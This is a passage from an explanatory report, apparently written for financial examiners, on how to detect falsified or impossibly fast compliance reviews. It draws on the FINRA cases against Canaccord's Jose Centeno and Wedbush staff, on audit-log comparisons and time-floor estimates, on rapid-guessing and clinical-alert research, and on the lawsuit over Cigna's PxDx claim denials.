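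With a cap, the capacity calculation always comes out well, because the firm has adjusted the workload to fit the staff. An examiner can spot this by plotting alerts against transactions over time. If a bank's business grows by a third and its monthly alert count stays almost exactly the same, someone has probably capped it. She should then ask for every change to the system's settings, who approved it, and what testing the bank did first.

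CommunityBank reduced its alerts by exempting customers instead. Its Bank Secrecy Act compliance officer excluded certain "well-known" customers from some of the monitoring rules, and some of them turned out to be criminals. Money Laundering Watch observes that this cut alerts without reducing the risk. Compliance Services Group, a consultancy, likens the case to U.S. Bank's and says both banks adjusted their risk tolerance to fit their budgets. The comparison is fair, though CommunityBank's exemptions would be harder to detect from monthly totals. An examiner would need the list of exempt customers and the reason for each exemption.

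Instinet, a New York broker that serves institutional investors, closed alerts unread even though there were few of them. In January 2026 it settled with FINRA and several stock exchanges, without admitting or denying the findings. NYSE American's *Letter of Acceptance, Waiver, and Consent* (2026) finds that the firm failed to review 98% of about 3,800 alerts for spoofing before the market opened. The alerts arose over about 1,150 trading days between January 2019 and July 2023, an average of three or four a day. At five minutes each, one person could have reviewed them in less than 20 minutes a day.

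The first-level reviewers, who worked for an affiliate of Instinet, closed nearly all of these alerts as "no further action" without a substantive review. Cboe BZX's *Disciplinary Decision* (2026), from another of the exchanges, explains that nobody noticed because second-level reviewers did not look at alerts marked that way. A firm with two levels of review on paper can therefore have none in practice if the first level decides what the second one sees.

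Workload did matter elsewhere at Instinet. The firm had too few people for its second-level reviews and completed thousands of them late, some by more than 60 business days. The first-level reviewers also handled other types of alert, so they may have been busier than the spoofing figures show. Until January 2020, they were instructed to review a random sample of ten alerts a day for each of certain alert types, although the firm's procedures required them to review every one.

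Instinet's alert count was also low because it checked only two clients for spoofing before the market opened. The examiner should therefore ask what share of the firm's business the alerts cover. The total fine of $1.2 million doesn't show how seriously the regulators took the unread alerts, since it also covers failures in the firm's controls on credit limits and erroneous orders.

### Why false alarms don't excuse closing alerts unread

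If 98 in every 100 alerts are false alarms, someone who closes them all unread is right 98% of the time but catches none of the misconduct. The firm pays for the review to find the other two. At that rate, Velocity's first 150,000 alerts would have included 3,000 worth pursuing.

When U.S. Bank removed its caps and went back over earlier transactions, it found 24,179 additional alerts and filed 2,121 suspicious activity reports, according to federal prosecutors. That is about one report for every eleven alerts. More than 90% of the missed alerts may have been harmless, but the bank had still failed to report some 2,000 matters it later considered suspicious.

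A firm that closes alerts unread also cannot know how many were false alarms. To find out, it has to review the alerts properly, or at least a random sample of them. Velocity had no basis for saying that its cross-trade alerts were mostly false alarms, since it had investigated almost none of them. A compliance manager who defends a bulk closure by saying that the alerts were mostly false alarms should be able to produce the sample.

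Too many false alarms are still a problem, but hiring 400 people to read 38,000 alerts a day would be a poor solution. If a firm of Velocity's size gets that many alerts, its system probably has bad settings. The firm should test which rules produce only false alarms, change them, and record its reasons. It should also keep checking some of the transactions that the new settings exclude. U.S. Bank did this, but stopped when it disliked the results. Someone at the firm has to judge which rules to change, and do so openly. A clerk who closes 1,000 alerts in an afternoon is in effect changing the rules too, but without testing the change or telling anyone.

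### Who is at fault when nobody could do the work

Under Rule 3110, the firm has final responsibility for supervision. An analyst at CommunityBank did not choose her load of 100 alerts a day, and punishing her for reading quickly would not have given the bank a fourth analyst. She does have some responsibility for what she records. If she cannot get to an alert, she can leave it open and tell her manager, so that the backlog shows the shortage of staff. Marking an unread alert as reviewed hides that shortage from anyone who could fix it. A manager who sets a daily closure target that nobody can meet honestly is more to blame for those false marks than she is.

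In the U.S. Bank case, FinCEN penalized an executive far senior to the analysts. In 2020 it imposed a $450,000 penalty on Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, for his part in its failures. According to FinCEN, his subordinates and the bank's regulators had warned him about the caps, and his staff had told him they were stretched too thin. He was senior enough to act on the warnings but did not do enough.

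The main argument for holding individuals liable is that penalties on firms alone may not change much. Shareholders pay the fine, often after the managers responsible have left. The fine can also be small compared with the cost of doing the reviews. If a reviewer costs $80,000 a year, Velocity's $1 million fine would have paid for about two reviewers over the nearly six years FINRA's findings cover. A firm that thinks it might never get caught could decide to risk the fine. A senior officer who might have to pay personally has a stronger reason to demand more staff, and a better argument when the finance department refuses.

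Individual penalties can also fall on the wrong person. A compliance officer often answers for a programme whose budget somebody else sets. If she asked for ten analysts and received three, a personal fine punishes her for a decision she opposed. Capable people may then avoid jobs at the understaffed firms that most need them. Fear of liability may also lead officers to file reports on every doubtful customer, which moves the backlog from the firm to the government. Worse, it may discourage staff from putting warnings in writing, since a memo that protects its author can later be used as evidence against the person who received it.

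These objections are strong when an officer is penalised merely because of her title, but much weaker when she knew that the staff could not do the work, had the power to change the staffing or the settings, and chose to hide the shortfall. LaFontaine's case, as FinCEN describes it, is close to the second kind. An officer who asked for more staff in writing, reported the backlog to the board and left the alerts open would have a good defence. The examiner should ask for staffing requests, the replies to them and board papers that report the backlog, because these show how senior the people who knew about the shortfall were.

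Outside examiners can share the blame. CommunityBank's examiners gave it satisfactory or strong marks through 2019, but FinCEN later found that the bank had wilfully failed to run an adequate programme in those same years. Money Laundering Watch points out that the marks presumably reassured some of the bank's leaders, and that nothing suggests the bank misled the examiners. Good marks don't excuse an officer who knew that three analysts could not keep up, but they make it harder to blame a director who relied on them. The examiners would have had a reason to look further if they had divided the daily alerts by the number of analysts.

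## Comparing sign-offs with system logs: the Canaccord and Wedbush cases

Counting alerts and hours can show that a team did not review everything it signed, but it cannot show which sign-offs are false or who made them. To test a particular sign-off, the examiner needs a second record of the review that the reviewer did not write and cannot change. Investigators compared sign-offs with such records at two US brokers, Canaccord Genuity and Wedbush Securities.

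### Canaccord's unread reports

Between 2018 and 2022 Canaccord was one of the five largest US dealers in cheap shares traded outside the stock exchanges. These shares attract fraud because so few people trade them that a small group can push up the price, and because the companies often publish little about themselves. Canaccord relied mainly on exception reports to pick out suspicious trades. FinCEN found in its March 2026 order that, until late 2021, the firm had four employees to review more than 100 different reports, and all four had other duties.

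The daily report on low-priced shares could run to 50,000 lines. The employee who handled it filtered it to show only trades of more than a million shares that also made up over half the day's market volume, and conceded that this was to "manage" the amount of work. The wash-sale report often ran to more than 50 pages a day, and one employee stopped reviewing it. It was among the reports the firm left unread for up to four years.

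Canaccord's anti-money-laundering officer and its head of trading compliance did not check that the reviews were taking place. Neither asked why many of the reports had not led to a single escalation over several years. The firm traded nearly $70 billion of shares priced under $5 between 2018 and 2022, in a market known for fraud, so a working set of reports should have led to some escalations. Independent testers examined the programme every year and also missed the problem.

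A consultant has since been reviewing the trades. Early results show that Canaccord failed to file at least 160 suspicious activity reports, which FinCEN estimates would have covered thousands of transactions. In early 2021, for example, shares in Oncology Pharma rose from 42 cents to $50 in less than two months. Canaccord handled nearly $100 million in suspicious trades in the stock between January and August and did not report them in time. Two stock promoters later pleaded guilty to securities fraud. Even a careful reader of the exception reports might have missed the scheme, because several of the reports also had bad settings or missing data.

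Of the $80 million penalty, Canaccord pays $35 million to the Treasury and $20 million each to the SEC and FINRA. FinCEN suspended the remaining $5 million on condition that the firm completes the review of past trades and files the missing reports. The SEC's parallel order covers reports the firm failed to file from February 2019 to March 2022, according to Paul Weiss' *FinCEN, the SEC and FINRA Assess an $80 Million Penalty*. InvestmentNews' *Record $80M fine for Canaccord Genuity LLC should serve as ‘wake-up call’* reported that Canaccord's parent company described the deficiencies as historical and said it had improved its surveillance systems and hired more staff.

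FINRA had already disciplined the two managers in June 2025, suspending the former chief compliance officer and the former head of trading compliance and fining them a combined $15,000 (Jarvis, 2025, *FINRA Fines Ex-Canaccord Compliance Head Over Monitoring*). GRIP's *FINRA fines former CCO at BD firm over surveillance lapses* notes that the chief compliance officer was also the anti-money-laundering officer. According to FinCEN, the person who held that post for most of the period knew that FINRA had cautioned the firm in 2014, 2017 and 2018 about its surveillance.

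### A log that nobody could edit

FINRA also brought a case against Jose Centeno, who worked in the trading compliance group from July 2017 until Canaccord dismissed him in September 2021. FINRA charged him with recording reviews he had not done, rather than with failing to do them. Centeno contested the charge and represented himself at the hearing. In FINRA's *Department of Enforcement v. Jose L. Centeno* (2024), the panel found that he had falsely marked 383 exception reports as reviewed.

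Centeno was supposed to review five reports every day. Four of them were in eQube, a surveillance program that an outside company supplies to brokers. To review a report, he logged in with his own user name and password, chose the report by name and date, and opened it. He could then flag trades, attach screenshots and type notes, and he finished by clicking a button labelled "Reviewed".

The program recorded who took each of these steps, with the date and time, and when the user logged in and out. This audit trail was write-once, so nobody could alter an entry after eQube had added it. If a reviewer corrected a mistake, the program kept the original entry and added the correction as a new one. The head of the company that developed eQube explained this at the hearing, and the panel saw no reason to doubt the data.

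Michael Pierce, a FINRA investigator, used the audit trail and the reports to establish when eQube had generated each report, when Centeno had marked it as reviewed, how many transactions it contained and how long he had spent on it. Centeno was responsible for 3,063 reports during his time at the firm and marked 979 of them as reviewed, all on 60 days in a period of more than 1,000 trading days. He marked reports on only two days in 2020 and three in 2021. Someone who reviews reports daily would normally leave marks on most working days, so the dates alone suggested that he was signing in batches.

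This does not make all 979 marks false. Centeno marked one wash-sale report from 30 January 2019 the next day, much as he was supposed to, and FINRA did not charge him over it. The table shows the 383 marks over which FINRA did charge him.

| Report | Reports marked | When he marked them | Transactions in them | Average time per report, by batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wash sales | 60 | May to July 2019 | 113,174 | 8 to 18 seconds |
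| Trades just after the market opens, which may be meant to move the price | 72 | May to September 2019 | 28,528 | 15 to 45 seconds |
| Manually marked trades, to check that the firm reported them correctly | 53 | June to September 2019 | 1,717 | 18 to 42 seconds |
| Trades outside the best available prices | 32 | January and February 2019 | 268 | 14 to 43 seconds |
| The same report | 29 | September 2021 | 749 | 90 seconds to 13 minutes |
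| Low-volume shares | 137 | September 2021 | Not counted | No log |

The wash-sale total in the table differs from the one in the decision. The panel printed 55,340, which is the sum of only the last two of the four batches it lists. All four add up to 113,174. The panel used the lower figure to estimate that Centeno had falsely marked reports containing over 85,000 transactions. It also counted each of the 137 low-volume reports as a single transaction. The correct total is 144,436 even without the low-volume reports. The mistake understated the harm and does not affect the finding against him.

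### One batch, step by step

On 6 May 2019 Centeno marked seven wash-sale reports from April as reviewed. They contained 9,208 transactions. He spent an average of nine seconds on each report, about 63 seconds in total, so he would have had to check 146 transactions a second. Even at one second per transaction, which is far too little for a real check, the batch would have taken 153 minutes.

A real check would have taken much longer because the report alone could not show whether a trade was a wash sale. Canaccord's customers included other brokers, and the same broker might appear on both sides of a trade because it was buying for one of its customers and selling for another. Centeno would have had to find out who those customers were. When FINRA's lawyer went through the figures with him and asked whether he had marked the seven reports without reviewing them, he agreed that he had.

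Centeno marked another 18 wash-sale reports that day, and 44 of the reports on trades just after the opening. He spent about 21 minutes on the 69 reports, which together contained 62,977 transactions. Reviewing them at one second per transaction would have taken 17 and a half hours.

The delays are further evidence of this. The wash-sale reports he marked on 6 May ran from 1 March to 25 April, so the oldest was 66 days late and the newest 11. If an examiner plots the delay for each report in date order, the line stays flat and close to zero for a punctual reviewer but forms a sawtooth for someone who signs in batches, because the delay shrinks from one report to the next until the batch ends, then jumps up again. The pattern is visible even if the log doesn't record when reports were opened.

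Delay alone doesn't prove that a review was false, since a reviewer who has fallen behind may catch up honestly. The panel also had Centeno's admission that he had not reviewed the 27 reports he marked, at about 13 minutes each, on 20 September 2021.

The eQube log also could not show what Centeno did in other programs. To check a trade made just after the opening, he had to look it up in the firm's order management system, which he estimated took 30 seconds to a minute. If a reviewer says he did his checks in another system, the examiner can ask for that system's log too. A log with no look-ups for hundreds of reviewed trades would be strong evidence against him, regardless of how fast he reads.

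### A spreadsheet that anyone could edit

From June 2019 Canaccord kept the record of low-volume reviews in an Excel spreadsheet on the trading compliance group's shared drive. The spreadsheet listed about 50 kinds of report, and reviewers typed their initials next to each date. It had no column for the low-volume report until September 2021, so for more than two years Centeno had no place in it to record any reviews he did.

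Around the beginning of that September, Centeno's supervisor and the chief compliance officer called to ask about his progress on these reports. He said he had reviewed them "sporadically", but later admitted to investigators that he had not been reviewing them. His supervisor told him to make sure the spreadsheet reflected his reviews because the chief compliance officer wanted to see it. Centeno added a column to the 2020 spreadsheet and typed his initials beside 137 randomly chosen reports.

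There were 253 trading days in 2020, so he credited himself with just over half of them. He left the gaps on purpose, because a full column would have contradicted what he had told his supervisor. An examiner might easily take such gaps as a sign of honesty, assuming that someone inventing a record would make it complete.

The file's metadata, which is information the computer stores about the file, included a time stamp from September 2021, so investigators could tell that he had entered the initials long after the reports came out. Such time stamps are weaker evidence than a write-once log because they usually show when someone last saved the whole file, and the next save can replace them. Backup copies are better if the firm has them, since a copy of this spreadsheet from January 2021 would have had no low-volume column.

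The spreadsheet also could not show who had typed the initials. At the hearing, Centeno admitted entering some of them but suggested that a colleague might have added others. The panel called this far-fetched, since he had no evidence for it and could give no reason why anyone would do it. FinCEN's order makes the idea somewhat more plausible, because in it Canaccord admitted that a second employee had falsified records to show that he or she, or colleagues, had reviewed reports. The panel was probably still right, because Centeno had told investigators in October 2021 that he entered the initials himself. Unlike the spreadsheet, eQube required a personal password for each mark, though the MCAP case shows that someone other than the owner can have a password.

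Canaccord gave FINRA a false record of these reviews on 3 September 2021. It told FINRA in May 2022 that the record did not appear to be accurate.

The dates of the marks also cast doubt on part of FinCEN's account. FinCEN dates the falsified records to late 2020 and describes the nearly 400 documents, evidently Centeno's, as a response to FINRA's requests. But of the 383 marks in the panel's decision, Centeno made 217 in 2019, 166 in September 2021 and none in 2020. FinCEN's date may be when the examination turned to these reports, or when the second employee acted. Either way, Centeno made more than half of the false marks at least a year before the requests that FinCEN says prompted them. An examiner who suspected only records made after her first letter would have missed the 2019 marks.

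### Centeno's defence

Centeno argued that nobody had trained him or told him what to look for, and that the task was "humanly impossible". He also had to answer regulators' inquiries and deal with problems in the order system. He pointed out that years passed before anyone at the firm asked about his reviews.

Much of this was true. Canaccord has since admitted that it gave the work to people with no experience of anti-money-laundering reviews, offered no formal training until November 2021, and left them to teach themselves. The panel also thought the firm could have trained and supervised him better.

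The panel rejected Centeno's defence because FINRA had charged him with making false records. If he could not have reviewed the reports, his marks recording that he had done so were false, so his evidence about the workload helped to prove the charge. The panel also held that he should have sought guidance if he did not understand the job. Centeno said he had told the chief compliance officer that the low-volume report "wasn't really working" and had received no reply.

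He could have left the reports unmarked, as he did with about 2,100 of his 3,063. In four years he had not lost his job over the blanks, which undermines his excuse. The blanks also reflect badly on his managers, who could have found the problem by looking at a list.

The panel suspended Centeno for 12 months and fined him $10,000. He had cited settled cases in which, he said, people who falsified records were suspended for no more than six months. The panel replied that people who settle may get lighter sanctions, and that none of those cases involved someone whose job was to monitor others. The panel also held against him that he had once been a FINRA examiner and knew how much examiners rely on a firm's records. The suspension was due to begin on 21 October 2024 if the decision became final.

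His fine was two thirds of what his two managers later paid combined. That is defensible if inventing a review is worse than failing to supervise one, which is usually true. But the managers had far more power to fix the lack of training.

### Wedbush and the missing dates

By the time of the hearing, Centeno was a compliance officer at Wedbush, a Los Angeles broker that had earlier faced its own case over altered records. That case concerned the reporting of trades in municipal bonds, which are debts of states and local governments. Brokers generally have to report these trades within 15 minutes. In April 2012 FINRA asked Wedbush for evidence that it had supervised this reporting in the last quarter of 2011, when 162 of its reports appeared to be late.

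A compliance manager at Wedbush asked colleagues for "proof of supervision" and added that it would be good if someone signed the "report cards". These are monthly summaries of how often a firm reports late compared with similar firms. Brokers can print them from a system run by the Municipal Securities Rulemaking Board (MSRB), which writes the rules for the municipal securities market.

Shiva Naby, a trading assistant with no compliance duties, found the report cards and sent them to Peter Auzers, the head of municipal trading, who signed them on 23 April 2012. The MSRB's system had printed that date on them in two places. According to FINRA's *Department of Market Regulation v. Peter Julijs Auzers and Shiva Naby* (2016), Naby whited out the dates and sent the cards to the compliance manager, writing that Auzers had signed them "during the review period".

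FINRA's examiner, Christine Harrison, knew these reports well and noticed that the dates were missing. She printed her own copies from the MSRB's system, compared them with Wedbush's, and asked the firm for the signed originals. Naby no longer had access to them, so she printed a new set, removed the dates again and had Auzers sign a second time. Harrison then saw that the signatures were in different places in the two sets and that the printed lines near the missing dates had different breaks.

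Harrison also obtained the MSRB's usage log, which shows when a firm's staff log in and which reports they look at. Nobody at Wedbush had reviewed the report cards in the last quarter of 2011. She got both the log and the clean copies without going through Wedbush, so nobody there could have tampered with them.

Even without the log, an examiner could have seen that the claim in Naby's message was impossible. A summary of December's trades cannot be complete until December is over, so nobody could have reviewed it within the quarter. An examiner can often check in a minute whether a document existed on the day someone supposedly reviewed it.

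Naby said that the dates "didn't look right" to her and that she had not thought they mattered. The panel agreed that her alterations were not very sophisticated, but it rejected the idea that she had not meant to hide them, because she had told nobody. It suspended her for two years and fined her $25,000. Centeno received a lighter penalty for falsifying far more documents, but FINRA charged him only with falsifying his firm's own records, whereas Naby had falsified documents that were on their way to a regulator.

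### Why the panel cleared the supervisor

FINRA had also accused Auzers, alleging that his undated signatures gave the false impression that he had reviewed the cards in 2011. He admitted that he had never looked at them that year. He said he had felt able to sign because he had already checked the same trades by watching them on screen every day and going through daily reports of cancelled trades and weekly exception reports. He conceded that these might not have covered every late trade on the cards.

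The panel believed him, and not only because of his manner as a witness. On the day he signed, he emailed colleagues describing his daily checks and saying he did not know what "report cards" were. Someone planning to pretend he had reviewed the cards months earlier would be unlikely to have put that in writing. When he first signed them, the true date was printed next to his signature, and he did not remove it. He also readily told investigators when he had signed.

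His daily checks may well have been better supervision than reading the cards. The cards give monthly totals rather than individual trades, so a supervisor could study one closely without learning which trades were late or why. But a signed card was easy to show a regulator, while most of his on-screen checks left nothing on paper. The MSRB's log proved that nobody had reviewed a particular document in a particular quarter, but someone could still have supervised the trades.

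The panel's finding that FINRA had not proved that Auzers altered the cards to mislead does not show that he supervised the trades well. Wedbush settled the separate charge that it had failed to supervise its trade reporting. To test Auzers's account fully, an examiner would look for each late trade in the exception reports the firm had kept and ask for the login records of the trading systems he said he had watched.

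Centeno's panel was stricter about late sign-offs. It held that his initials on the 2020 reports would have been false even if he had looked at the trades in 2021, because they made it appear that he had monitored the trading as it happened. The two decisions are compatible because Auzers signed next to the true date, while Centeno's initials were undated. A reviewer who has fallen behind can avoid the problem by writing the actual review date beside the sign-off.

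### False clocks and failed accusations

Even an automatic time stamp can be wrong if the software takes the time from the user's computer. In 2021 the PCAOB sanctioned Deloitte's Canadian firm after audit staff changed the date settings on their computers so that their sign-offs on audit papers would carry earlier dates. A log that used the clock on a central server, which the reviewer does not control, would have prevented this.

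People also backdate the rules that a review is supposed to follow. Canaccord's second employee backdated versions of some of the firm's policies and procedures to suggest that they took effect earlier than they did. An examiner can look for the email or other message used to send the policy to staff. If a procedure is dated 2018 but nobody received it until 2021, the reviewers cannot have been following it in between.

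Suspicions of forgery are not always confirmed, however. FINRA found that a broker named Black had testified falsely that he had inspected four branch offices, and that he and his firm had produced fabricated documents to support this. For this, it barred him from the industry and fined the firm $73,000. The SEC set aside those findings and sanctions in December 2023 and sent the case back, and FINRA's appeal body dismissed the remaining charges in June 2025, according to FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions August 2025* (2025). Before concluding that the paperwork for a visit is fake, an examiner should look for travel bookings, expense claims and door records, which could also protect an honest inspector.

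### How to make the comparison

The examiner should first look for a log outside the reviewer's control, and preferably outside the firm's. The surveillance software vendor may have one, as may an exchange or regulator whose website the reviewer had to use. Holiday records and remote-access logs can also help. They may show, for example, that a supervisor signed 40 reports during a week when she was on leave and never logged in, which would need an explanation.

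The records differ in what they can settle:

| Record | Who could change it | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| eQube audit trail | No user | Which account opened and marked a report, when, and for how long | Whether the person read it |
| MSRB usage log | Nobody at Wedbush | Whether anyone at the firm looked at a report | Whether someone checked the trades another way |
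| Canaccord's spreadsheet | Anyone with access to the file | That someone typed the initials | Who typed them and when |
| The spreadsheet's metadata | Potentially anyone who saved the file again | When someone changed the file | Which entries changed |
| Signed paper report | Anyone holding the paper | That someone signed it | When, if the date is missing |

Next she should compare the time of each sign-off with the times in the matching log entries. She needs to check first that both systems use the same time zone, or a reviewer in New York may seem to have signed reports hours before opening them. Each report should have been created first, then opened, then signed off. Individual times are more useful than averages, because an average of 22 seconds could hide one careful review among dozens of quick clicks.

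When she groups the sign-offs by day to find bulk closures, she should also mark the dates of any examiner's letter, internal audit or question from a manager. In Centeno's case, 166 of the 383 false marks fell in the month when his supervisors asked to see his work. She should ask about every entry in a cluster like that.

Finally, she should check who can edit the record rather than rely only on the firm's description of the system. She can ask a member of staff to try to change an old entry while she watches. If the change goes through and the system keeps no trace of the earlier version, she cannot tell from the record whether an entry is the original. She should repeat the test with an administrator, who may be able to change entries that ordinary users cannot.

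## How short a review is too short

A log that nobody can edit gives the examiner a review time for each item, the interval between opening it and signing it off. To judge whether that was long enough, she needs a time floor, the shortest time in which someone could have reviewed the item. A review time below the floor is strong evidence against a real review, but a longer one proves little, because the reviewer may have left the item open while at lunch.

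### Building a time floor

The examiner starts with the firm's written procedures and lists the steps they require. She then counts the items and estimates the least time each step could take:

*Time floor = (items to read × seconds to read each) + (outside look-ups × seconds for each look-up)*

Suppose a report lists 40 trades and a quick reader needs three seconds for each. The procedures also require him to look up one in ten of the trades in another system, and each look-up takes 30 seconds. Reading takes two minutes and the four look-ups take another two, so the review takes at least four minutes. If the procedures let him check a sample, only the sampled trades count toward that minimum. Nobody at Canaccord had told Jose Centeno that he could sample, so he had to review every transaction in his reports.

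To estimate how long the steps of a review take, the examiner can time a competent colleague on some old reports. She can time the system's response to a look-up herself, since that doesn't depend on experience. The reviewer's own estimate is useful too, but she should consider his motives. He has reason to understate the time if he is accused of skipping reviews, or to overstate it if he blames his workload.

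She should round down at every step, so that a reviewer who falls below the minimum can't claim it was set too high. FINRA's lawyers did this when they allowed only one second per transaction for Centeno's wash-sale reports.

### Testing the floor on two of Centeno's reports

A threshold of one second per transaction was enough to expose the wash-sale marks, but it is too lenient for a report in which every entry needs a look-up. Canaccord's FID4025 report listed trades that staff had marked by hand, usually about 30 a day. To check one, Centeno had to find it in the firm's order management system and confirm that the firm had held the right number of shares beforehand. He agreed that this could take one or two minutes per trade.

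The FID5023 report was easier to review. It listed trades priced outside the best quotes in the market and showed each trade's price with the bid and ask, so Centeno could usually check a trade without opening another program. Three seconds is a reasonable guess for comparing those numbers. The table shows his time per transaction, calculated from the figures in FINRA's decision.

| Report | Date marked | Reports | Transactions | Total time | Time per transaction |
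|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID4025 | 13 June 2019 | 9 | 249 | 3 minutes | 0.7 seconds |
| FID4025 | 18 June 2019 | 13 | 435 | 4 minutes | 0.5 seconds |
| FID4025 | 19 June 2019 | 14 | 578 | 5 minutes | 0.5 seconds |
| FID4025 | 4 September 2019 | 17 | 455 | 12 minutes | 1.6 seconds |
| FID5023 | 24 January 2019 | 25 | 170 | 6 minutes | 2.1 seconds |
| FID5023 | 5 February 2019 | 7 | 98 | 5 minutes | 3.1 seconds |
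| FID5023 | 16 September 2021 | 2 | 165 | 3 minutes | 1.1 seconds |
| FID5023 | 20 September 2021 | 27 | 584 | Nearly 6 hours | 36 seconds |

On 4 September 2019 Centeno spent an average of 42 seconds on each of 17 FID4025 reports, or 1.6 seconds per transaction, which is above the one-second minimum. By his own estimate, a check took one to two minutes per transaction, so he would have needed more than seven and a half hours at the lower figure and more than 15 at the higher. He may have exaggerated, because his defence was that the job was impossible. But even at six seconds per transaction, a tenth of his lower estimate, he would have needed 45 minutes rather than the 12 he spent.

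The total also limits how many transactions he could have checked. At a minute each, he could have finished at most 11 of the 455. At the hearing he admitted only that he had not reviewed every transaction, though he had earlier told investigators that he had reviewed none of these reports.

The early FID5023 batches are harder to judge from time alone. At two or three seconds per transaction, a fast reader might just have compared the prices. Centeno admitted that he had not reviewed those reports either, but without his admission an examiner would have needed other evidence, such as the months of delay before he opened them.

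The last batch would pass any sensible minimum review time. Centeno logged 13 minutes per report, about 12 times what the three-second estimate would require, yet he admitted that he had not reviewed these reports either. The decision doesn't explain why his times grew, but he marked the reports after his supervisors had asked to see his records. He may have left each report open while he did something else, or waited on purpose to make the log look better. If he had several reports open at once, the six logged hours could also have fitted into a much shorter session, which the login and logout times would show.

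### What exam researchers know about cut-offs

Education researchers have tried for about three decades to tell from response times whether someone thought about a question. When a test has no consequences for pupils, some answer before they could have read the question, which researchers call rapid guessing. *Does the choice of response time threshold procedure substantially affect inferences* (Rios and Deng, 2021) combined 19 studies that each tried at least two ways of setting a response-time cut-off on the same test.

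The simplest method is a fixed cut-off, such as three seconds for every question. A variant estimates reading time from the length of the question, as an examiner does when building a time floor. Other methods start from the times pupils took. If some pupils guess and others work, a chart of their times may have two humps, and the researcher puts the cut-off in the dip between them. Newer methods also use the answers, and set the cut-off at the response time where pupils begin to do better than chance.

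In six of the seven studies that made the comparison, methods based on recorded times identified a larger share of pupils as guessers than cut-offs set without data. The choice of method made almost no difference to a group's average score, but it can change an individual's result. Rios and Deng advise against using fixed cut-offs to judge individuals because these cut-offs miss too many guesses.

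An examiner has reason to be more cautious than someone scoring a test, because a reviewer can lose his job over a false accusation, while a missed guess only makes a score slightly less accurate. She can use a low floor to decide which sign-offs to challenge as false, and a higher cut-off from the chart of times to decide which ones to review again. She still needs the floor because the chart only shows who is fast compared with colleagues. If everyone on the team clicks without reading, their times would form a single hump, with no dip to mark a cut-off.

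This research also links very short times to poor answers. Rios and Deng cite evidence that rapid guesses are right about as often as chance would predict. The link is weaker for people who glance at the question first. In *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions*, Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues (2026) simulated test answers, so they knew which ones were guesses. In the simulation, a typical honest answer took 1.8 seconds, a typical guess after a glance took 0.67 seconds, and a typical blind guess took 0.09 seconds.

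They then found the cut-off that made the fewest mistakes. When 100 of every 1,000 answers were blind guesses, it counted 13 of them as honest. When the guessers glanced first, it counted 56 of the 100 as honest and wrongly flagged about four honest answers. Even the best cut-off made these mistakes because the two groups' times overlapped. *Gauging Misclassification in Rapid Guessing Identification in a Fast-Paced Vocabulary Test* compared nine methods with people's measured reaction times on a real vocabulary test and found that the methods misclassified between 8% and 16% of answers.

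Reviewing a trading report takes far longer than answering a vocabulary question, so these percentages don't apply here, but examiners probably face the same difficulty. They can catch someone who clicks through alerts without reading them much more easily than someone who skims each one and closes it.

### How long doctors look at warnings

Hospital software interrupts doctors with warnings, for example that two drugs may interact badly. Researchers call the time between a warning's appearance and its dismissal the alert dwell time. McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues (2015), in *Alert dwell time*, calculated it from old log files for 25,965 drug-interaction warnings. The median was eight seconds, and the range was one second to 82 minutes. Doctors spent less time on the warnings they saw most often.

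*Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (Elias, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) examined 1.2 million warnings of other kinds at Duke University's hospitals and clinics. Staff closed 67% of those for hospital inpatients in under three seconds. The median time was 2.2 seconds when they could accept a warning with one click and 7.1 seconds when they had to type a reply or choose one from a menu. Some of the extra time must have gone into typing and choosing, so if a firm starts to require closing notes, its review times will probably rise even if nobody reads more carefully. Elias and colleagues could not tell whether spending longer on a warning led to better care.

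*An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance*, by Baysari, Zheng and colleagues, tested whether spending more time went with better decisions. In the study, 127 university students entered 60 prescriptions, with warnings on 10%, 50% or 80% of them depending on the group. All the students then entered the same 20 prescriptions, ten of which set off a warning. The 10% group spent a median of 15.6 seconds on each, while the other two groups spent 10.8 and 10.2 seconds.

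The slower group did no better. The three groups responded correctly to 87%, 91% and 86% of the warnings, and the time a student spent on a warning had no measurable relation to whether the response was right. This suggests that once someone has had time to read a warning, extra seconds are poor evidence of a better decision. Most of the times were longer than five seconds, though, so the experiment provides little evidence about one-second clicks. The students also had little clinical knowledge, and an expert might make better use of the time.

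### The Cigna case

In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 through a system called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The software looked for mismatches between a patient's diagnosis and the tests and procedures Cigna considered acceptable for it, and a doctor then signed the denial, according to *Cigna sued over new AI-powered claims system* (Becker's ASC Review, 2023). One customer who sued Cigna had been denied cover for an ultrasound after her doctor suspected a risk of ovarian cancer.

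The plaintiffs argue that California law requires a doctor to review each claim individually. They allege that Cigna's doctors instead denied claims in batches, according to Akin Gump's *Cigna Faces Class Action Lawsuit Regarding Automated Claims Decisions*. A doctor who spends ten minutes on a list of 500 claims and then denies them all has averaged 1.2 seconds per claim, but that average doesn't show how long he spent on any one of them. He could have studied a few closely and ignored the rest.

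The total time is more informative. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. If a real review takes at least a minute, the doctors could have reviewed at most 6,000 of the claims, or 2%. The lawsuit also alleges that one medical director rejected 60,000 claims in a month, according to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023). If she had worked eight-hour days and done nothing else, she would have had about ten seconds for each claim.

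Cigna called the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory". InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims* reported that the company, in asking the court to dismiss the case, said the lawsuits rested on a "fundamental misunderstanding" of how PxDx works and when the company uses it. If the software only matches a diagnosis code against a list, a doctor may have little to add by opening the patient's file, but then the doctor's sign-off also adds little. Cigna would need to show that the law allows it to deny such claims without an individual review.

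Axios also reports that customers who appealed won about 80% of the time. That rate is a poor guide to the other denials, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

A federal court in California allowed the class action to proceed on 31 March 2025, according to NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025). InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* describes some success for Cigna too. The March 2025 ruling didn't decide whether the doctors' reviews were adequate, and it is unclear how far the case has moved since.

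### When the clock misleads

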